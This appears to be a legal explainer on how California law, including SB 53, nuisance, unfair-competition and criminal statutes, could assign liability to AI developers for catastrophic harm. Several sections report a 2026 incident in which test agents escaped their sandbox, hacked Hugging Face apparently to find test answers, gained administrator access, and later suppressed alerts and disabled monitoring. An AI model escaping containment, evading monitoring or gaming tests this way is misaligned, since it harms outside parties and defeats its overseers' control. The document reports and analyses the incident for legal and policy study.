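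SB 53 gives this rule an unusual effect because large developers must comply with their own frameworks. A company that breaks a promise on its website does not normally violate a statute, but a large developer that promises in its framework to install a detection system before release, and then releases the model without it, violates SB 53. If the presumption applied, the developer would have to justify releasing the model without the system. That could decide the earlier example in the families' favour, because the jury there finds the two sides' experts equally convincing about the system's value.

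The developer would argue that SB 53 exists to inform the public, not to prevent attacks. That argument is strong if the developer failed to file a report, but weaker if it left out a safeguard, because the statute defines a framework as a set of measures to manage and reduce catastrophic risk. Those measures seem intended to protect the people a catastrophe would kill. No California court appears to have decided the question.

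The need to prove causation would defeat claims based on many other violations. If the developer published its framework a week late, the attacker would almost certainly have killed the same people anyway. Even for the missing detection system, the families would have to show that the system would probably have stopped the attacker.

SB 1047 might have helped the families less than its stricter duties suggest. If a statute requires only reasonable care, the families have to prove a lack of reasonable care to show a violation, so the presumption does not help them. The presumption would have helped only with the bill's more specific requirements, such as the duty to keep detailed test records.

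### A promise the developer has to make

Even without the presumption, SB 53 gives families more of the framework evidence they could already use in a negligence case. Before 2026, companies chose whether to publish a framework. Now every large developer must publish one that covers ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights, outside testing and the dangers of using models internally. Families could therefore compare the defendant's framework with its competitors' on each subject.

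A developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. If it removed the detection system from its plans shortly before releasing the model, it would have to explain publicly why. Such changes could be common. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

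The reports that accompany new models may be even more useful. In them, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The families could quote those summaries in their complaint, before they had any right to demand internal documents, and this could help them survive an early motion to dismiss. Developers can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must keep the complete information for five years, so the families could ask for it later.

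A developer can protect itself by promising very little. A promise to "use monitoring where appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to screen every request about nerve agents. SB 53 doesn't say how detailed a framework must be, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists this among the choices California still has to make in applying the law. Unless the state requires detail, a company's lawyers may have more influence over its framework than its safety researchers do.

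### Reports of earlier incidents

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. These reports could be powerful evidence in a later case. A developer that reported in March that its model had helped someone make a chemical weapon would have difficulty claiming in June that nobody had foreseen the danger.

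The families couldn't get the report from the state through a public records request, because SB 53 exempts these reports. They could still ask the developer for its copy during the lawsuit. The developer might object on grounds such as trade secrets, but a judge can limit who sees the document. SB 53 doesn't bar using the report in court, and a company's own statements are generally admissible against it.

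Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the incidents without naming the companies. If the summary described several models escaping from tests, every developer would find it harder to argue that the next escape was unforeseeable.

The 24-hour rule does not create a duty to warn the police about dangerous users. In most cases an incident becomes reportable only after someone has died or been injured, or after a catastrophic risk has caused harm, so the rule doesn't cover a user who is still planning an attack. Even if SB 53 had been in force in June 2025, it would not have required OpenAI to call the Canadian police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

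### Why the Hugging Face attack didn't count

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how narrow the reporting rule is. OpenAI had switched off the usual safety filters to measure how well its models could hack. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test.

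According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, California's position was that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. Nobody had died or been injured, so three of the statute's four categories of incident clearly didn't apply. The fourth covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

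The law's exclusion for safety tests is narrower than KQED's explanation, which says it covers the kind of test OpenAI was running. The exclusion applies to a test designed to make the model deceive its developer and get around its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and the models weren't supposed to leave the test environment. A better argument for the state is that exploiting a software flaw isn't "deceptive", or that the attack didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, though both points are open to dispute.

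The gap came from bargaining over the bill. The Assembly committee's list of changes includes one that limited some types of incident to those that actually caused harm. SB 1047 would probably have covered the attack, because it would have required developers to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own or a critical failure of technical controls. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED soon after the attack that he still considered SB 53 strong. By September, according to Pho, he was arguing that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

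Even without a reportable incident, the attorney general could seek a penalty under SB 53 if OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework for internal testing, or had made misleading statements about how it managed catastrophic risk. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the attack in November 2026, accuses OpenAI of giving the public false assurances about its tests, but its title page cites the laws on unfair competition and nuisance, not SB 53. The state doesn't appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53 so far.

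### Attempts to strengthen the law

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to request changes to the law. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack closely matches this description. The requirement might not cover a model that escaped and shut down a hospital without accessing any confidential information, although that would be far more likely to kill people.

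The legislature doesn't seem to have amended SB 53 before its 2026 session ended. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Newsom signed related bills in September, including SB 813, which sets up a system of independent audits. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's main definitions, including the 10^26 threshold, by January 1, 2027.

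Another of the September laws may be more useful to some victims than SB 53. It requires companies that make genetic material to follow safety guidelines, verify their customers and check what they ship, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). If an attacker used a model to design a virus and then ordered its parts from a company that made none of these checks, the victims could also sue that company. They would have a good argument for negligence per se, because the law is meant to keep such material away from people like the attacker.

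New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach as California's legislation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and Illinois laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, but it too leaves enforcement to the state.

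## What can the state of California itself sue or prosecute for?

Besides enforcing SB 53, California can sue an AI company for creating a public nuisance or for unfair business practices, and it can prosecute the company for a crime.

Unlike the 60 families, the attorney general can sue before anyone is hurt. The attorney general mostly asks a judge to order the company to change its behaviour and pay penalties, rather than to compensate victims. The attorney general can also demand documents before suing, which a family normally can't.

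### The suit over the Hugging Face attack

California's main case of this kind against an AI developer concerns the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part, and Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

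In August a group of state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI's safety failures posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States", as City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reported. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30. On November 16 he sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group, in San Francisco Superior Court.

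The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them without proper oversight, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. The complaint also describes an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the larger figure is OpenAI's own count of lost control, not of confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the incidents may have been minor, but the state says it can't tell because OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking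 spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance and unlawful practices. That would mean adding monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the return of any money OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the alleged violations.

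OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also quotes Pusateri saying that OpenAI has published detailed reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and will keep working with Bonta's office. An industry-wide problem is not in itself a defence, but other companies face similar accusations. Four days before the state sued, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) named Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI. The plaintiffs in that case are nonprofits, so they have to show that they lost money or property themselves, and they can't collect penalties.

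No court has yet ruled on California's claims. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving the papers to respond, so OpenAI may not file its first formal answer before mid-December.

### What makes something a public nuisance?

Section 3479 of the Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly, to include anything "injurious to health" and anything that obstructs the free use of property and so interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of it. Under section 3480, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons" at the same time, even if some suffer more than others. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about a gang that had taken over a San José neighbourhood, the California Supreme Court added that the interference must be both substantial and unreasonable. A judge decides whether it is unreasonable by comparing the harm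 with the social value of the defendant's conduct.

The state argues that the possible harm outweighs the social value of *unsafe* testing. This framing is clever because hardly anyone would defend unsafe testing. OpenAI will want the judge to consider the value of testing dangerous models in general. That value is considerable, because a developer that never tests a model for hacking skills won't know whether it is releasing a model that can hack.

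The number of people affected is a bigger difficulty. Hugging Face is one company, and the other known incidents involved a limited number of systems, so the state relies on the risk to anyone with an internet-connected computer. OpenAI can answer that this risk is speculative. It can also argue that each owner's right to keep intruders out of a computer is private, and doesn't become a public right because many people hold it.

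Older law gives the state some help, because courts have sometimes treated gunpowder stored near houses as a nuisance before it exploded. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, also argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. That spending would be a present cost, which is easier to prove than a future disaster.

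The state must also persuade the judge that a danger remains, because an order may be unnecessary if OpenAI's new safeguards work. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's report this autumn that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. That makes it harder to argue that the danger ended in July.

### The lead paint case

The most useful precedent is *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), in which ten California cities and counties sued companies that had sold lead paint decades earlier. The trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for making homes safe. The Court of Appeal upheld the nuisance finding but limited it to homes built before 1951, because it found too little evidence about the effect of later advertising. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

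The companies were liable because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes with actual knowledge that this would endanger children. Selling a dangerous product or failing to warn about it would not have been enough. The court also rejected the argument that the danger was a private matter for each household, because the community shared an interest in housing that didn't poison children. The cities and counties didn't have to prove whose paint was in which house.

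| | Lead paint | OpenAI's tests | The invented attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company did | Promoted the paint for use indoors | Ran agents that attacked other people's computers | Sold access to a model |
| What it knew | That lead paint indoors would endanger children | That the models could hack; whether it knew they could escape is disputed | Depends on its tests and internal warnings |
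| Who was at risk | Children in a great many homes | Potentially anyone online | The 60 victims and any future ones |
| What a judge could order | Payment for making homes safe | Safer test environments and better monitoring | A system for detecting dangerous users |

The decision should help California show that a danger spread across many private properties can be a public nuisance. Knowledge will be harder to prove, because Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" but the court in the paint case required actual knowledge of the hazard. OpenAI could argue that it knew its models were dangerous but believed it had contained them. The state's best evidence would be any sign that managers knew about earlier escapes and continued testing.

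*ConAgra* would help the state much less after the hypothetical attack, because the paint companies advertised the use that harmed children and no developer advertises its chatbot for killing people. If the developer had published the weights, a judge couldn't order it to retrieve the copies, although the paint fund in *ConAgra* suggests the judge could make it pay for other protection.

### Has nuisance law grown too broad?

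Nuisance law developed to deal with problems like blocked roads and foul smells, and critics say that states now use it to avoid the limits of product liability. A state doesn't have to prove that a product was defective or link it to a particular victim, and it can sue over old conduct if the danger continues. A federal appeals court warned in a 1993 asbestos case that nuisance could become "a monster that would devour in one gulp the entire law of tort". Oklahoma's highest court took a similar view in 2021, when it overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson.

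California has continued to use nuisance claims against companies that sell lawful products. In 2023 it sued oil companies over fossil fuels, combining nuisance with claims about misleading advertising, according to CNN's *California sues 5 major oil companies, accuses them of deceiving public*. California is not the only state to use nuisance against OpenAI. In June 2026, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleged that ChatGPT had become a "dangerous public nuisance" and asked a court to end it. Eight other states sued OpenAI on October 14, but *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) says those suits focus on how the company designed and marketed ChatGPT, especially the risks to children.

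A further objection in AI cases is that, if California wins, a judge may have to decide how isolated a test environment must be and how many people should monitor it. The legislature could have set such standards in SB 53 but chose not to.

The usual answer is that *ConAgra* already limits nuisance claims. Merely selling something risky doesn't create a nuisance, and the remedy is to remove the danger, not to compensate everyone it has hurt. California also has a better answer in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was running the agents itself when they broke into someone else's property. That looks more like a factory's fumes drifting onto a neighbor's land than the sale of a risky product. The objection is much stronger against a nuisance claim over the invented attack, in which the developer sold a service and a customer misused it.

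### Unfair competition and the $2,500 penalty

California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The state needs to prove only one of the three.

An "unlawful" practice is one that breaks another law. The state says OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. But California's computer crime law generally requires that the intruder acted knowingly, and OpenAI can say that nobody there knew about the break-in until it was over. In an August blog post quoted by Engadget, OpenAI wrote of agents that "take dangerous actions that no human directed". AB 316 may stop OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as an excuse for the harm, but it probably doesn't remove the need to prove knowledge where another law requires it.

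The "fraudulent" part looks easier for the state. It must show that OpenAI's public statements were likely to deceive people, but not that anyone relied on them or lost money. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while failing to follow its internal policies. If internal documents confirm this, the state could win without extending nuisance law. OpenAI might reply that its statements were too general to mislead anyone.

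The total penalty depends on what the judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents is one violation, the two defendants owe at most $400,000 between them, or $2,500 each per incident. The total can be far higher if the judge counts each misleading message instead. In 2022 California's Court of Appeal upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on about 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

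The 60 families would receive none of these penalties. The law also lets a judge order a company to refund money that people paid because of an unfair practice, such as subscription fees, but it doesn't provide compensation for a death. A victory for the state could still help the families, because a California judge can prevent a company that fully contested an issue in court and lost from contesting it again against someone else. A settlement usually wouldn't give the families this advantage.

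### When a company commits manslaughter

California can prosecute a company as well as its employees, because the Penal Code counts a corporation as a person. In June 2020 the utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire. A worn hook on one of its power lines had broken in November 2018 and started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise.

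PG&E was fined about $3.5 million, the maximum available, or roughly $41,000 for each death. The whole fine equaled about two hours of the company's revenue. PG&E also paid $500,000 towards the cost of the investigation, and nobody went to prison.

California's criminal fines are mostly fixed amounts per offence, so they don't rise with the size of the company. At PG&E's rate, the developer in the invented case would owe about $2.5 million for 60 deaths. In the larger-risk version, a 2% chance of that fine adds only $50,000 to the expected cost of leaving out the $20 million detection system.

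A conviction can have more serious consequences than the fine. California courts must order offenders to repay their victims' economic losses, which would be up to $600 million in the invented case, although the families couldn't collect the same loss twice. (PG&E's victims sought compensation through its bankruptcy.) A judge can also put a company on probation and supervise how it operates, but this may not prevent another disaster. When the Camp Fire started, PG&E was already on federal probation for crimes connected with a 2010 gas explosion that killed eight people. When the probation ended in 2022, the judge called PG&E "a continuing menace to California".

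Manslaughter is also much harder to prove than negligence. The prosecutor must show beyond reasonable doubt that the company's carelessness was extreme enough to amount to indifference to human life. Releasing a model after a manager read a specific warning that people would probably die might meet that standard, but leaving out a barely worthwhile precaution wouldn't. The Camp Fire also differs from the hypothetical attack because no murderer came between PG&E's conduct and the deaths. A closer parallel would be a model that escaped from a badly run test and shut down a hospital.

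### Concealing a serious danger

Section 387 of the Penal Code makes it a crime for a company or a responsible manager to keep quiet about some serious dangers. It could apply even if nobody has been hurt. A prosecutor would have to prove that:

- the company had information that would convince a reasonable person of the danger
- normal or foreseeable use of the product created a "substantial probability" of death or serious injury, which the people exposed couldn't easily see
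- one of the agencies listed in the statute regulates that kind of danger
- the company knowingly failed to notify the state's workplace safety agency in writing and to warn affected employees

The company has 15 days to do this, but must do it immediately if there is an imminent risk of death or great bodily harm. It generally doesn't have to report a danger that it removes in time. A company can be fined up to $1 million, and a manager can go to prison for up to three years.

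The statute's definition of a product includes services and intangible goods, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to settle whether a chatbot is a product. The list of agencies is a much bigger obstacle, because it includes the regulators of medicines, cars, aircraft and nuclear power but none that generally regulates AI models. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, isn't on the list.

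In the invented case, the developer could also argue that a 2% chance of an attack is not a "substantial probability" of death. Section 387 fits a specialised model better. Suppose a developer sells hospitals a model that sets drug doses, and the federal Food and Drug Administration regulates it as a medical device. Testers find that it regularly recommends fatal doses in a way that doctors wouldn't notice. If managers keep selling it without telling the state or warning exposed staff, the company and those managers could face prosecution.

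## Who in the company answers, and could the company pay?

The 60 families could sue a manager who ignored a danger, but few managers could pay even a small part of $1.5 billion, so the main target would be the developer itself. Because an employer is liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, the law would treat a manager's refusal to buy the detection system as the company's own.

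The rule doesn't cover everything an employee does. In *Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995), a technician sexually assaulted a patient during an ultrasound examination. The California Supreme Court held that the hospital wasn't automatically liable, because he had acted for personal reasons unrelated to his job. The rule probably wouldn't cover an engineer who stole a model's weights and sold them to a terrorist group, either. The families would then have to show that the company itself was careless, perhaps by letting hundreds of people copy the weights.

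Employees are also personally liable for their own carelessness, but California's Labor Code generally requires employers to cover losses employees incur in doing their jobs. A tester who missed a problem is therefore unlikely to have to pay personally.

### Parent companies and shareholders

Shareholders, including parent companies, can normally lose only what they invested. If a developer with $100 million belongs to a parent worth $1 trillion, the victims' families may be able to collect only the $100 million.

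Courts sometimes ignore this separation, or "pierce the corporate veil." To do so, a California court must find that the company and its owner were not really separate, and that treating them as separate would be unjust. In *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961), a girl drowned in a public swimming pool run by a company with almost no assets. The California Supreme Court said that a director who had helped run the company could owe the damages, because nobody had tried to give it enough money for the risks of its business. The court reversed the judgment against him only because he hadn't been a party to the first lawsuit. The same argument could apply to a start-up that trained a dangerous model with $5 million in the bank and no insurance. A court is very unlikely to call a $200 billion company underfunded, even if it could cause $2 trillion of damage.

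A parent company can also be liable for what it did itself. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the federal government wanted the former parent company of a polluted chemical plant in Michigan to pay for the clean-up. The US Supreme Court held that the parent would be liable if its own people had run the plant's pollution-related operations, but not merely because it owned the subsidiary and shared directors with it. The Court sent the case back for more evidence about a manager who worked only for the parent and had been heavily involved in the plant's environmental decisions.

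*Bestfoods* interpreted a clean-up statute, but courts make a similar distinction in injury cases. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), which followed a fatal refinery fire, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a parent isn't liable merely for setting a tight budget, but can be liable if it directs how the subsidiary carries out the cuts and can foresee that someone will get hurt. An AI developer's parent would therefore be fairly safe from liability if it only told the developer to spend less, but much more likely to be liable if its own executives read the test results and cut the $20 million detection system from the budget.

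Several companies may be behind one chatbot. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the nuisance and consumer-protection suit over OpenAI's ChatGPT, names five companies behind it.

| Company | Role, according to the complaint | Likely argument for liability after a mass killing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit parent that sets the safety mission and publishes rules for the models' behaviour | It took part in the safety decisions itself |
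| OpenAI Group PBC | Builds, markets and distributes ChatGPT | It was careless, or sold a defective product |
| OpenAI OpCo | Develops ChatGPT commercially and manages subscriptions | It was careless, or sold a defective product |
| OpenAI Global | Direct parent of OpenAI OpCo | Weak, unless it did more than own the subsidiary |
| OpenAI Holdings | Owns the core intellectual property | Weak, unless a court pierces the veil |

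The complaint describes these roles to show that Florida's courts have jurisdiction over each company, and OpenAI may dispute the descriptions. The last row could matter a good deal if the careless company owned very little and a sister company held the valuable technology. All five are Delaware companies, so a California judge might apply Delaware's rules on piercing the corporate veil, which are generally harder to satisfy than California's.

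Investors are even less likely to be liable. Google and Amazon hold Anthropic shares that normally carry no votes. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. That control doesn't make them liable as shareholders, but they could be liable as executives for decisions they made themselves.

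### Executives

An executive doesn't owe damages just for being in charge. The leading California case on personal liability is *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). A woman in a Los Angeles housing complex put up outdoor lights after a burglary, and the association's board ordered her to take them down. She switched them off, and that night an intruder attacked her. The California Supreme Court let her sue the directors personally. It said directors can be liable if they order or join in careless conduct, or if they should have known about a danger under their control and carelessly failed to act.

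A chief executive who read the safety team's memo and personally rejected the detection system would be in much the same position as that board, but one who never heard about the memo would have a good defence unless they had reason to ask.

The Florida Attorney General wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, alleging that he directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release, and personally chose which features went into production. Florida law governs that case, but Altman is also a defendant in the Tumbler Ridge suits in California. The allegations are broad, and at trial the plaintiffs would need evidence of particular decisions, such as evidence that he read a specific warning and overruled it.

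Even a billionaire executive might not be able to pay a mass-casualty judgment. Delaware law also lets a company reimburse executives who acted in good faith, and large companies usually promise to do so and buy insurance to cover the expense. Suing an executive may therefore add little money while the company is solvent, but it matters more if the company goes bankrupt.

### If another company takes over

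In an ordinary merger, the surviving company inherits all the liabilities. A company that buys only another's assets generally doesn't, but the California Supreme Court listed four exceptions in *Ray v. Alad Corp.* (1977). The buyer is liable if it agreed to take on the seller's liabilities, if the deal was really a merger, if the buyer is the seller under a new name, or if the sale was meant to escape the seller's creditors.

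The court then added another exception. Ray had fallen from a defective ladder. Its manufacturer had sold its factory, brand name and customer list and then dissolved, while the buyer kept making the same ladders. The court held the buyer strictly liable, partly because the sale had left Ray with nobody else to sue and the buyer was profiting from the old company's reputation.

A rival that bought a failed developer's weights and brand and kept selling the model would look much like the buyer in *Ray*. But that exception applies only to strict product liability claims, so the families would again need a court to treat the model as a product. They would also struggle if the rival hired the engineers and licensed the technology without buying the company, or if it bought the assets in a bankruptcy, where a judge can often approve a sale free of older claims.

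### Punitive damages

Section 3294 of the Civil Code allows punitive damages for "oppression, fraud, or malice". Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, so the families wouldn't have to show that anyone at the company intended the deaths. They would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for the rest of their claim.

A company owes punitive damages for an employee's malice only if an officer, director or "managing agent" took part, approved the conduct, or knowingly kept on a dangerous employee. The California Supreme Court has defined managing agents as people with real discretion over company policy. The head of safety at an AI developer might qualify, but an engineer who secretly switched off a filter wouldn't.

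In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old passenger. There was evidence that senior managers knew about the crash tests and kept the design although the fixes were cheap. The jury awarded the boy $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million, and the Court of Appeal upheld the lower figure. The case is a problem for companies because a jury that finds a memo comparing cost and harm, as the Hand formula does, may treat it as proof of malice.

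California doesn't normally allow punitive damages in a wrongful-death claim by the victim's family. They are available in the estate's survival claim, but generally only if the victim lived for a while after the injury or lost property before dying. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Suppose all 60 victims lived long enough to have $50,000 each in hospital bills. The survival claims would then be worth $3 million in compensation, and punitive damages of nine times that would be $27 million. Some courts would consider the wider harm and allow more. But even if the company was certain to owe the $27 million after an attack, a 2% chance of an attack would add only $540,000 to the expected cost of leaving out the $20 million system.

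A criminal conviction could change this, because section 3294 allows punitive damages in a wrongful-death claim if the defendant has been convicted of a felony for the killing. A manslaughter conviction could therefore cost a company the size of an AI developer far more than the fine. If a court limited punitive damages to the amount of compensation, as courts often do when the compensation is large, a developer that owed $870 million in compensation could owe another $870 million in punitive damages.

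### What directors owe the company

Shareholders can also sue the directors on the company's behalf to make them pay for a disaster. The usual basis is *In re Caremark* (1996), a Delaware case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge explained that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is breaking the law. Under later Delaware decisions, directors are liable if they made no real attempt to do this, or if they had a system and knowingly ignored its warnings. A foolish decision alone isn't enough, so most of these suits fail early.

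Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a suit against Boeing's directors to continue because the board allegedly had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and didn't regularly discuss the subject. The directors' insurers agreed that year to pay $237.5 million. The money went to Boeing because the directors had allegedly failed the company, and none of it compensated the dead passengers' families.

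Catastrophic misuse is as central a risk for a frontier AI developer as crashes are for an aircraft maker. Directors who never asked for the results of danger evaluations could therefore face a serious shareholder claim. SB 53 makes that failure less likely, because it requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal governance. Shareholders would more plausibly argue that the directors saw the warnings and did nothing. If the directors had discussed the test results and decided in good faith to release the model, they would probably win, even though a jury might still find the company negligent.

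### A company that can't pay for the worst case

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court would award. This may not be a serious problem in the invented case, but the possible losses from AI go far beyond 60 deaths. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a judgment-proof company has less reason to be careful because it can't lose more than it has.

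Suppose a company worth $200 billion faces a 0.1% risk of causing a $2 trillion catastrophe. A $400 million precaution would halve the risk.

| | For society | For the company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a catastrophe | $2 trillion | $200 billion |
| Expected loss without the precaution | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Expected loss with it | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Value of the precaution | $1 billion | $100 million |
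| Cost of the precaution | $400 million | $400 million |
| Worth buying? | Yes | No |

If the company has to pay for every catastrophe it causes, whether or not it was careless, it will buy the precaution only if the company is worth at least $800 billion, because 0.05% of $800 billion is $400 million.

Negligence law gives a company somewhat more reason to take the precaution, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986. A company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the precaution saves it the whole expected loss rather than half of it. The company then needs to be worth only $400 billion for the precaution to be worthwhile. If the precaution cost $150 million, it would save the $200 billion company $200 million under negligence but $100 million under strict liability, so the company would buy it only under negligence. This advantage disappears if a court can't work out which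 precaution the company should have taken.

The largest developers may be worth enough to cover these particular figures. The Florida complaint puts OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion. Before Anthropic listed its shares, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that investors expected a value above $1 trillion. A smaller company that published equally dangerous weights would have much less to lose.

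Share value is also a better measure of a company's incentives than of what victims could collect. The owners can lose the full $850 billion, but victims couldn't collect that much, because the shares would be worth far less the day after a catastrophe. If the disaster would destroy the business anyway, the threat of damages gives the owners hardly any extra reason to be careful.

The table also assumes that managers calculate rationally. Trout argues that AI companies have other reasons to take too little care, including competition for customers, overconfident founders and, in some industries, the hope of a government bailout.

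### How much money do the developers have?

Anthropic could pay for the invented attack. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, quotes $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30, 2026. The full $1.5 billion loss is a little over 1% of that. Anthropic has already agreed to a settlement of the same size with authors whose books it had allegedly copied, and later held the largest share offering on record.

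But most of the money is already committed. The filing lists about $450 billion of cloud-computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic can't cancel. In early November, Fortune reported that an updated filing put Anthropic's total future spending commitments at about $895 billion. A company that looks very rich today can have little left to pay victims who win their case five years later.

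### How much would insurance add?

Insurers currently cover very little of the possible losses. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to about $300 million for emerging AI risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* calls that a small fraction of what the lawsuits then pending might require. The figure is disputed and more than a year old. If a developer with $300 million of cover owed the families $870 million, it would have to pay the remaining $570 million itself.

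According to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, OpenAI was considering setting aside some of the roughly $60 billion it had then raised from investors. It had also discussed creating a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures, but said at the time that it didn't have one. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for risks such as hacking. A captive can make sure some money is available for claims, but that money is still the company's own unless the captive buys cover from outside insurers.

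Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that after a catastrophic AI incident "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity or expertise to provide enough cover. The company might be unable to buy some kinds of AI cover at a reasonable price, or at all (National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Anthropic also told investors that the liability limits in its customer contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" for harm done by AI agents (Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*).

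Companies write these sections partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed investors, so they tend to list everything that could go wrong. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. These lists could still help victims prove that a danger was foreseeable. The filing says that bad actors could use Anthropic's models to develop weapons, and that models have been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions".

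Deployers mostly rely on ordinary business insurance policies, and insurers are trying to exclude AI from them. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* says that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage.

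Those numbers overstate how much cover companies have lost, because filing an exclusion only allows an insurer to use it, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. Econofact points out that many existing policies already cover AI risks, and that an insurer may struggle to prove that AI was involved in, say, a cyberattack. In the invented case, proving AI's involvement would be easy because the police have the attacker's conversations with the chatbot.

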